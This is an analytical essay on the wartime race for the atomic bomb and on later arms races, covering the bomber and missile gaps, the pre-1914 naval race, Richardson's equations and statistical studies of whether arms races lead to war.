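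The Americans feared Germany throughout, but nobody in Washington had learned anything new about German progress. The evidence that a bomb would work had grown stronger since 1939, and many of the scientists assumed that the Germans knew it too. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence reports to support this. A year later some of the best physicists in the country were studying how to poison an enemy's food supply with radioactive material, because they feared that Germany had a working reactor and might do it first. Germany did not have one, and the Americans abandoned the idea once they decided that a German radioactive attack was unlikely.

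Ord puts American spending at about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans, and about half a million worked on it at some point. Only 8% of the money went on scientific research, and most of the rest went on enormous factories, above all those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium.

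The Manhattan Project took a smaller share of the economy than its reputation suggests. It cost $1.83 billion in total, about 0.75% of one year's GDP. The peak year was 1944, when the government spent 51% of that total, or about 0.38% of GDP. (Ord also gives the peak as a two-thousandth of GDP in one place, but that would be only about $120 million, an eighth of what the government spent on the project in 1944.) The whole project cost as much as nine days of the American war effort.

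### What the other powers were doing

All five major powers Ord compares had official nuclear programmes during the war, but only the United States tried to build the bomb on an industrial scale.

| | Official work began | Largest wartime effort | Result by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 1939, as a crash programme from 1942 | About 125,000 workers and $1.83 billion in all | Three bombs exploded |
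| **Britain** | 1940 | Early lead in theory, then scientists sent to the American project | A share in the American bomb |
| **Germany** | 1939 | About 10 million marks in all | No working reactor |
| **Japan** | 1941 | About 100 researchers | No bomb |
| **Soviet Union** | 1939, cut back in 1941 and revived in 1943 | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 | No working reactor, but detailed American secrets |

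*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate of the German budget that comes to $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar. The electricity bill at one of the Oak Ridge plants was almost twice that. This was not an arms race by Wallace's test, which requires abnormal growth on both sides.

The gap opened late, though. In the spring of 1942, someone who could see both programmes would have had trouble telling which was ahead. By that autumn the Americans had spent $15 million, not far from the German figure. In April 1942 German physicists built an experimental reactor that gave off more neutrons than they put in, three months before the Americans did.

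### Why Germany did not try

The German army lost interest when the war started to go badly. By October 1941 German forces were bogging down outside Moscow and the economy was under strain. On 5 December Erich Schumann, who oversaw the army's nuclear work, told the institutes doing it that the work was justified only if they were certain of a useful result in the foreseeable future. They could not give that assurance. At a conference on 16 December the army decided to cut its funding sharply and hand the project back to a civilian research council.

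In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, met Albert Speer, Hitler's new armaments minister. The scientists told Speer that a bomb was possible in principle but Germany could not realistically produce one in time. Heisenberg asked for modest funds and got them. Reed calls the meeting pivotal, while *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* treats it as confirming a decision the army had already made. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), the Germans gave up on a bomb because it would have been extremely expensive, slow and useless for winning the war. Speer started the crash programme for the V-2 rocket only after giving up on the bomb, and Popp and colleagues link the two decisions.

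Speer later recalled asking Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction would certainly stay under control, and getting no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler disliked the possibility that the earth might turn into a glowing star under his rule. This may have put Hitler off a little, but time and money are enough to explain the decision.

Popp and colleagues' analysis suggests that Germany would have been too late to build a bomb even if Speer had said yes. They think a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, because making one took two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labour. The alternative was plutonium, which forms from ordinary uranium inside a reactor and which chemists can separate far more cheaply. The American plutonium plant, at Hanford in Washington State, cost about half as much as the V-2 programme. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might have had a few plutonium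 bombs in 1944, with luck, if it had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940, more than a year before Roosevelt approved the American effort.

Ord rates the German threat higher. He believes that Germany had the industry to build a bomb, since by his account it spent more on the V-2 than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. But according to Popp and colleagues, the V-2 cost 2 billion marks, or about $800 million, less than half of what the Americans spent. The burden on Germany's smaller economy was similar, though, so Ord's broader point has some merit. He sees the shortage of first-rate scientists as the bigger obstacle. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists cited before 1933 had emigrated, and some of them, including Peierls, were helping the Allies.

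Historians still argue about whether the scientists who stayed in Germany were trying to build a bomb. Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), leaves the answer to his readers. In a passage that Popp and colleagues quote, he says that if trying means an industrial effort, the German state plainly did not try, but if it means working as hard as they could with what they had, the physicists did. Popp and colleagues disagree. They say the Germans never worked out how a bomb would function, which Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days, and that nobody in government ever asked them to. Secret British recordings of Heisenberg and nine colleagues in captivity show that the news of Hiroshima in August 1945 astonished them. Heisenberg later suggested that he had steered the project towards failure, and writers have argued about that too. Reed's review of Walker's book, *Mark Walker, Hitler's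 Atomic Bomb* (2025), lists less dramatic causes of the failure, such as poor coordination, low priority and limited resources.

All these accounts agree that Germany ran a small research programme rather than a crash programme. But Germany held back partly because it knew little about the American programme. German intelligence apparently missed the vast American building sites, and Ord thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own programme if they had had good information about the American one in 1942.

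### The purpose changes

The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not rule out a German bomb while definite possibilities remained. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was talking about that race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies to search German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to get one soon.

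Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, asked to leave. He told reporters in 1995, when he won the Nobel Peace Prize, that he had joined the work in 1939 only to stop Hitler from using such a weapon (Los Angeles Times, *Anti-Nuclear Scientists Win Nobel for Peace*). *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) reproduces an interview in which he says he saw that his fear was groundless as soon as he reached Los Alamos, because if the Americans, with all their resources, were still far from a bomb, the Germans could not be close. He still stayed for most of a year.

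In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat recalls another shock in March 1944, when Groves said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were losing thousands of soldiers a day. Rotblat gives only the gist of the remark, and one dinner remark is weak evidence of government policy. When he asked to leave the project, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. They had to admit the file was worthless, but they made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

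Rotblat later listed several reasons why others with the same motive stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. He believed these people were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how their work was used.

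Few people had a chance to ask whether the project's purpose had changed. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, writes that fewer than a dozen people handled wartime policy. Officials kept most of Congress in the dark, and Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, told the scientists not to discuss policy. Under this secrecy, the cost rose to five times Bush's estimate of $400 million. The bomb had started as a deterrent to a German one, but by 1945 the officials in charge mostly assumed that they would use it, and against Japan, which had no bomb.

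Some scientists in Chicago did object. In June 1945 a group under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited site before using it, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off a nuclear arms race. Four senior physicists advising the government, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, reluctantly concluded that no harmless demonstration would make Japan surrender. On 17 July Szilárd and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using the bomb, and to consider the danger of an arms race. Ord reports that the petition passed through James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who opposed it, and that it never reached Truman. According to Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*, many scientists organised politically after the government ignored these appeals.

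The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August had killed about 140,000 people by the end of the year, and the bombing of Nagasaki three days later killed perhaps 60% as many. The main argument for the bombings was that an invasion of Japan would have killed far more. Some officials also wanted to end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share in occupying Japan. According to Szilárd, Byrnes also said that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Historians still disagree about whether Japan surrendered because of the bombs, the Soviet attack on Manchuria that began on the day of the Nagasaki bombing, or both.

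### The rival that did appear

The Soviet Union gained more than any other country from the Allied project. It began its atomic spying in 1940, with Germany, which Soviet officials also thought most likely to build a bomb. That year they guessed that the Americans were working on one because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Soviet scientists may have seen the British results slightly before the Americans did.

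Spies gave the Soviet programme detailed technical information. Soviet physicists had wrongly decided that a reactor could not run on natural uranium, and they knew nothing of plutonium until spies told them in 1943. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, handed over a detailed design of the plutonium bomb. One Soviet participant said the spies supplied 10,000 typed pages in total. Ord reports the common estimate that the espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

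Stalin expanded the Soviet programme right after Hiroshima, which had removed any doubt that an atomic bomb would work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Four years after the war, the United States was therefore in a real nuclear arms race, largely because of a project it had begun out of fear of Germany. Walker's book traces the same chain, from reports of German work to the Manhattan Project and then to the Soviet effort.

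The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had foreseen this. In 1944 he proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of agreeing on joint control. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill dismissed the idea. Telling the Soviets would have revealed little, since they already had the secrets, although Churchill could not have known that. Later attempts at international control, such as the American Baruch Plan of 1946, also failed.

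### Did the scientists hasten a danger for nothing?

The harshest criticism of the atomic scientists is that they brought nuclear weapons into the world earlier than anyone else would have, perhaps by as much as ten years. Critics who make this argument accept that the scientists were brave, meant well and believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy. But Germany had decided against a crash programme before theirs was properly under way, and there was never a German bomb to deter. The United States might never have spent 0.4% of its GDP on such a gamble in peacetime, and without the scientists' lobbying it might not have done so in the war either. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing." Critics have made a similar complaint about the American missile build-up of the late 1950s.

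Haste also brought dangers. In 1942 Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues checked his calculation and found that this could not happen. They were right, but they worked in secret, had no outside review and strongly wanted the bomb to work. American weapons scientists had far more experience by 1954, but their prediction of the force of a hydrogen bomb test that year was wrong by a factor of three.

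One reply is that nobody could have known in time that Germany was not close to a bomb. From 1939 to 1942 Germany had an army programme, Heisenberg, Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, and the Norwegian heavy water plant. Ord thinks the decision to race was reasonable, even though signs of the American work slightly spurred the German programme. The critics mostly accept this about the early years. They find it harder to excuse that only Rotblat left the project when it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb.

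Someone might also have built the bomb anyway. Fission was public knowledge, and five governments were already looking into it. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union later got gas centrifuges to work. These separate uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods, and Ord argues that they needed only minor innovations. With centrifuges, a government could have built a uranium bomb for much less than the Manhattan Project cost. A delay of several years therefore seems more plausible than a world that never built the bomb. The delay might have been longer in the Soviet Union, which would have had neither American secrets nor the proof from Hiroshima that a bomb could work.

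A later bomb might have been safer, because Stalin died in March 1953 and his successors might have been more willing to accept limits. But the first bombs might also have arrived in the middle of the Cold War, with both sides close to having them and each tempted to strike first. Cheaper methods might have let more countries build them. Teller argued in July 1945 that using the bomb once would show people how terrible it was and make a nuclear peace more likely. Most of his colleagues thought it would set a precedent for using it again. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which fits Teller's view better, but one run of history can't show what would have happened otherwise. Since nobody can say how much harm the bomb's early arrival did, any estimate that includes that harm is partly guesswork.

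### A rough calculation

Invented numbers can illustrate what the decision depended on. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb counts as a loss of 100, and bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner counts as a loss of 10. Suppose also that a crash programme halves the chance of a German monopoly, since the Allies might finish first or at least be able to retaliate. If the chance of a German monopoly without an Allied programme is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* without the programme and 50*p* + 10 with it. The programme reduces the expected loss if 50*p* is greater than 10, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 20%.

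| Chance of a German monopoly | Expected loss without the programme | Expected loss with it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.5 | Hold back |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | Hold back |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | No difference |
| 40% | 40 | 30 | Build |

In October 1941, 40% would have been a defensible estimate of the chance that Germany would build a bomb. Germany had started early, and the MAUD estimates made a bomb look cheap. If Popp and colleagues are right, the true chance was already close to zero, but Roosevelt had to act on what he knew.

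By December 1944 the evidence justified a figure nearer 1%, and at that figure the calculation is heavily against the programme. Some of the harm could no longer be undone, because the factories existed and Soviet spies had already learned a lot. But the Americans did not yet have enough material for one bomb, so stopping would still have made a difference. If stopping could have avoided only 4 of the 10 units of harm, the threshold falls to 8%, which is still far above 1%. Anyone who wanted to continue needed another reason, and the war with Japan provided one that did not depend on a race. That argument may be a good one. If ending that war sooner was worth more than the harm of an early bomb, the project was justified even without a German rival.

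The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Someone who puts the harm from the early arrival of nuclear weapons at 30 would require a 60% chance of a German monopoly before starting. The programme can also increase the danger it is meant to guard against. Under the original assumptions, a 25% chance makes the programme just worthwhile, since the expected loss is 22.5 with it and 25 without it. But if news of the programme leads the rival to speed up, and the chance rises to 35%, the expected loss with the programme becomes 27.5, which is worse than the 25 expected from holding back.

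Reliable intelligence about the rival would have been very valuable. Suppose a government puts the chance of a real rival at 30%. If it builds, its expected loss is 25. If it could find out for certain, it would build only in the 30% of cases where it needed to, and its expected loss would fall to 18. That reduction of 7 is more than two thirds of the loss from hastening the bomb. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies did so little spying on the German programme before 1944, given how much effort they put into sabotaging its heavy water. They did have the British assessment of late 1943, which was about as good as such intelligence gets, but Groves wanted proof that there was no German bomb, and he kept building while he waited for it.

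## Did later arms races rest on mistakes, and did they lead to war?

General Groves kept building the atomic bomb in 1944 because nobody could prove to him that Germany didn't have one. American intelligence officers had the same difficulty in the 1950s working out how many long-range bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had. Twice within a few years, they forecast hundreds of weapons that did not appear.

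### The bomber gap

In July 1955 American air attachés watched an air show over Moscow and counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, in one group of ten and two of nine. US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many as they had shown. By 1956 the official estimate was that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection on the episode published by the CIA, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan explains how the analysts reached that number.

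Every Bison came from one factory in Moscow. The analysts worked out its floor space from aerial photographs the Germans had taken during the war. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would speed up with practice as American aircraft workers did, and that the Soviets would open a second factory later. They were also confident that the Soviets wanted enough bombers to attack all the important targets in the United States. American planners had calculated that this would take about 500, so a forecast of 500 looked right.

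Ed Proctor, who ran economic analysis at the CIA, found the error by studying the bombers' tail numbers. In photographs, these ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Air Force officers replied that the sample was too small. They had an interest in the answer, since a large Soviet bomber force was the best argument for a large American one. Army intelligence, whose service competed with the Air Force for money, sided with Proctor. Nobody has fully explained the air show, though some analysts later guessed that the same planes had flown past twice. The Soviet Union ultimately built fewer than a hundred Bisons.

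### The missile gap

The Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "missiles" and kept the number. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he announced in February 1959 that mass production had begun.

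The Americans had one good source of evidence, the Soviet test flights they could detect. By August 1958 they had detected only six tests of intercontinental missiles. Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, reckoned that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair's president, concluded that the CIA must be missing tests or hiding them, and he told Senator Stuart Symington. A committee investigated and found nothing to support his claim. Lanphier's sources had probably also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

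President Eisenhower was less worried than his critics. He had asked an aide what had become of the bomber gap and learned how many wrong assumptions lay behind it. He also had photographs from the U-2 spy plane, but he could not mention them to Congress because the flights were secret. Symington and other Democrats therefore thought he was either deceived or careless.

The official forecast of February 1960 can now be compared with the number of launchers that later analysts think the Soviets had.

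| | Official forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| **Mid-1961** | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| **Mid-1962** | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| **Mid-1963** | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

Some forecasts were less wrong than others. In August 1960 the Army and Navy predicted 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the director of the CIA predicted 400 and the Air Force predicted 700, though they all had the same data. But the Army and Navy also stood to gain from a low number, so few people took them seriously. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the Air Force, saw only the Air Force's figures. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 missiles, and did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

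The analysts' main difficulty was having to prove a negative. A working group studied about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the Soviet test range. Air Force officers replied that spy planes had not covered the whole country, and one intelligence general said the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax.

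Even then the agencies changed their minds slowly. In June 1961 they still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. On 6 September the CIA admitted, in a memorandum that the State Department has published, that this was "probably too high". Two weeks later the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented and kept its estimate at about 50. The figure of four comes from a later count, though many accounts give it as the estimate. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst at the time, also gave four in his memoirs and put the American force at about 40, which would mean a ten-to-one American lead.

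The Soviets had so few because their first missile was a poor weapon. It was enormous, it needed elaborate launch sites, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. The American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a handful and wait for a better design. The September forecast for mid-1963, which took this into account, was 75 to 125 launchers, and the actual number was 91. The analysts also estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of which could reach Europe, so the Soviet threat was mainly to America's allies.

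By then the mistake had already had large effects. According to Bird and Bird, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic attack at the same time. John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and his administration built 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the gap had turned out not to exist. Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, sent medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly as a quick way round his shortage of long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Bad intelligence was not the only cause. Khrushchev had encouraged the error with his boasts, and the Americans would have built missiles anyway, though probably fewer and more slowly.

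### Mistakes in the other direction

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA circulated a memorandum that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for such a bomb. The head of US naval intelligence, who had worked at Oak Ridge during the war, refused for years to believe that the Soviets had the bomb because he doubted that anyone else could have done what he and his colleagues did.

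Underestimates can feed an arms race too. The Soviet test shocked officials in Washington, and within five months President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. In 1974, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed, and found that most had been too low. The analysts had apparently overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap.

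So the known false gaps don't show that fears of a rival are usually exaggerated. They are a biased sample, because an exaggerated threat that led to a huge weapons programme makes a better story than a forecast that was roughly right. Overestimates are harder to correct, though. A government discovers that it has underestimated a rival when the weapon appears, but after an overestimate it has to keep looking for something that isn't there, while factories, jobs and officers' careers depend on the supposed threat.

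### The naval race before 1914

Britain and Germany had a real arms race before the First World War, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* names it as a classic case. In 1898 and 1900 the German parliament passed laws to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted it to be so strong that Britain would not risk fighting it. Britain had a small army and imported much of its food, so its leaders could not accept a comparable fleet across the North Sea. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made older ones obsolete, including most of Britain's own fleet. Germany was soon building dreadnoughts too.

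Even this race had a false gap. In 1909 British ministers warned that Germany might be building faster than it had announced and could have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Parliament approved eight new ships in a single year, but Germany turned out to have about half the number ministers had feared. As often happens, the British were right that Germany was competing with them but overestimated how fast it was building.

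Britain won the naval race with Germany. By 1914 it had about three of the new capital ships for every two German ones, and Germany had begun to give its army priority over its navy. Yet the two countries were at war by August. The race had helped to push Britain towards France and Russia, but the war began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. The competition between armies probably mattered more that summer. Russia was expanding its army under a programme due to finish in 1917, and some German generals preferred to fight at once because they feared they could not win after that date.

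Arms races can cause wars when a state that cannot keep pace launches a preventive attack, meant to stop its rival from gaining a future advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that such a state may try to disrupt its rival's programme, especially if it expects the rival to gain a decisive advantage.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, tried to describe such rivalries mathematically. Let *x* be what one state spends on arms and *y* what its rival spends. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each changes over time:

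dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, *ky* means that the more the rival spends, the faster the first state increases its own spending, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The term *ax* represents the restraint that comes from cost, since a state that already spends heavily finds it harder to spend more. The constant *g* represents grievance or ambition, which makes a state arm even against an unarmed rival. A negative *g* represents goodwill. The second equation works the same way for the other state, with *l*, *b* and *h*.

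Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1, that *g* and *h* are both 10, and that each state reacts moderately to the other, with *k* and *l* at 0.5. Spending stops changing when 0.5*y* − *x* + 10 = 0. Because the two states are alike, *x* = *y*, so each spends 20. If *k* and *l* are instead 1.2, each state reacts to its rival more strongly than cost restrains it, and spending grows without limit. The table shows what each state spends if both start at zero and adjust once a year.

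| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **k = l = 0.5** | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 20 |
| **k = l = 1.2** | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | No limit |

In general, spending settles down if *a* times *b* is greater than *k* times *l*. Grievances affect only the level at which it settles.

However, goodwill can matter a great deal when reactions are strong. Suppose *k* and *l* stay at 1.2 but *g* and *h* are −10. If both states start at 60, each wants to add 72 − 60 − 10 = 2, and a race begins. If both start at 40, the change is 48 − 40 − 10 = −2, and both disarm. Two pairs of states with identical attitudes can therefore differ in whether they race or disarm because they started with different numbers of weapons.

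Richardson's equations also show how a false gap can raise spending, because a government reacts to what it thinks its rival spends. In the earlier moderate case, both states settle at 20. If the first state always believes its rival is spending double the true amount, it settles at 40, and the second state, responding to the first's actual spending, settles at 30. If both states make the same mistake, spending never settles.

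Miller (2025), a political scientist who teaches this material, calls Richardson's model elementary but thinks it captures the core of an arms race. But it leaves out a lot. States in the model react mechanically, whereas Soviet leaders in about 1958 looked at an American build-up and decided to wait for a better missile. The model also doesn't include war. Richardson thought runaway spending would lead to war, but a state can keep spending until it is exhausted without fighting.

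### Does arming provoke or deter?

Robert Jervis set out two competing answers in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too, so when the rival arms in reply, it seems aggressive. Both sides grow more afraid until they reach a crisis that neither is willing to back out of. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and will attack if its intended victims look weak or unwilling to fight.

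People who hold the spiral view usually have 1914 in mind, while people who hold the deterrence view think of the 1930s, when Britain and France were slow to rearm against Hitler. The two views support opposite policies, because a concession may calm a frightened rival but encourages an aggressive one. Much of the argument about arms races is therefore about what the rival wants, which is hard to judge from weapons alone because frightened and aggressive states may buy the same ones.

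Soviet restraint is better evidence of their intentions. If Soviet leaders had been planning a surprise attack on the United States, their best chance would have been around 1960, when American bombers were vulnerable on the ground and the Soviets had a working missile, but they built only four launchers. Ellsberg wrote that this discovery practically demolished his belief that the Soviets were pursuing world conquest like Hitler's.

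Miller favours the spiral view. He finds the old maxim that those who want peace should prepare for war laughably simple, and follows the political scientist John Vasquez, who sees arms races as one of several steps towards war. Each step makes the other side more suspicious, strengthens hardliners at home and closes off peaceful options. Miller also asks why states start arms races, since countries on good terms rarely do.

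The kind of weapons a state builds can matter as much as the number. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on how many weapons could survive a surprise attack and strike back, not on matching the enemy's numbers. A hundred missiles standing in the open may deter less than twenty on submarines. The exposed missiles are also more dangerous in a crisis, because the enemy is tempted to destroy them first and their owner is tempted to use them before that happens. Wohlstetter's argument was sound, although his alarm was based on faulty intelligence.

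In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Charles Glaser argued that whether a state should build up its arms depends on its situation, including how strong its rival is, whether attack or defence has the advantage, and what the state knows about the rival's motives. Arming makes sense if the state could not otherwise defend itself or deter an attack, and if it will still be better off after the rival has responded. This is more likely when the rival is probably aggressive, or when the state can buy weapons that protect it without threatening anyone else. Restraint is better when the state's forces are already adequate, when the rival is probably just afraid, or when the rival can easily cancel out the state's gains.

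Under Glaser's distinction, an arms race is dangerous when a state that would be better served by restraint arms anyway, because it has misread its rival or because some group at home profits. If a state arms because it has no better option and war follows, the dangerous situation is to blame, and the weapons may even have helped the state.

By this test, Britain was right to outbuild the German fleet, since it could not have survived a defeat at sea. Germany's decision to build that fleet looks like a blunder, because Britain could afford to stay ahead and Germany gained an enemy. In the American response to the missile gap, dispersing bombers and putting missiles on submarines made sense even if there was only a modest chance that the forecasts were right, and neither step made a Soviet retaliatory force much less safe. Building hundreds of accurate land-based missiles was harder to justify,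 because they could threaten the few launchers the Soviets had.

### Counting the wars

Political scientists have also used statistics to study whether arms races lead to war. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. To identify arms races, he multiplied together the two states' recent rates of growth in military spending, which gave a high result only if both had been arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

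Critics soon attacked these results. Paul Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce Wallace's index. He also objected that it could give a high score to a build-up by one side alone. For example, if the index simply multiplied the two states' percentage increases in spending, two states that each raised spending by 10% would score 100, but so would a pair in which one raised it by 25% and the other by 4%.

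The two world wars caused a further problem because Wallace counted each pair of enemies separately, so a war with three powers on each side would appear as nine wars. He even counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as a pair, though the war had been going on for years. When Diehl recoded the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, the link between arms races and war almost vanished.

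In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to resolve the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. She found a link between arms races and escalation every time, and taking out the disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. Miller has since added his own count, which covers confrontations between long-term rival states. The table uses his summary of all four.

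| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace, 1979** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl, 1983** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample, 1997 (one of several tests)** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| **Miller, 2025** | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl's result is closer to the later ones than it first appears, and Wallace's 82% is the outlier. In Diehl's data, arms races nearly double the share of disputes that become wars, but with only 13 arms races this could easily be chance. If there were no link, we would expect about two wars among the 13, and he found three. In Sample's larger set we would expect about six, and she found 14. A difference that large would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000.

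The later figures suggest that a dispute after an arms race is roughly two and a half to three times as likely to become a war as other disputes, though about three quarters of disputes after arms races did not. In Miller's data, 90% of the wars began without a preceding arms race. He warns that his measure of military build-ups is unfinished, so the 90% figure may change.

The link between arms races and war may also have weakened since 1945. In later work on the major powers, Sample found that the link was strong before the Second World War and largely disappeared afterwards, and that disputes were less likely to become wars when nuclear weapons were involved. This fits the deterrence view, at least for nuclear-armed states. However, there have been few nuclear powers, and their most serious disputes mostly involve the same few rivalries, so counting disputes makes the postwar evidence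 look much stronger than it is.

### Cause or symptom?

States arm when they expect a war. If they are often right, arms races will come before wars even if the races do nothing to cause the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, complained that researchers had been arguing about whether arms races and war were linked without asking whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Sample (1998), in *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*, largely agreed.

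Differences in hostility between states can easily produce a spurious link between arms races and war, even if arms races have no effect. In a hypothetical set of 200 disputes, 50 are between bitter enemies and 150 are between states with milder quarrels. Bitter enemies go to war in 30% of their disputes and the others in 6%, whether or not they have been arming. But 40 of the 50 disputes between bitter enemies follow an arms race, compared with 10 of the other 150. As a result, about 25% of the disputes that follow an arms race become wars, compared with about 8% of the rest. These are almost exactly Sample's percentages.

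Miller's restriction to long-term rivals deals with part of the problem, because it leaves out states that had no reason to fight. But some rivals are more hostile than others, and the most hostile probably arm the most. A government that has already decided to attack will also arm first. Germany rearmed in the 1930s because Hitler wanted a war, so it makes little sense to say that the arms race caused the war.

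The counts could also exaggerate the danger of arms races because all four begin with a dispute or confrontation. The table therefore omits any case in which a build-up frightened a rival out of starting a dispute. A better study would follow pairs of rivals year by year, in peace as well as in crises, and test whether a jump in arms spending changes what happens next. Wallace himself was fairly careful, calling arms races "an important early warning indicator", and they can be useful for that even if they are only a symptom.

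### The war that did not happen

The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and never fought each other directly, which defenders of deterrence regard as their best evidence. The two powers had incompatible ideologies and quarrelled over Berlin, Cuba and much else for four decades. In earlier centuries, such a rivalry would quite likely have ended in war. Leaders on both sides knew what a nuclear war would do to their own countries, and this clearly made them more careful.

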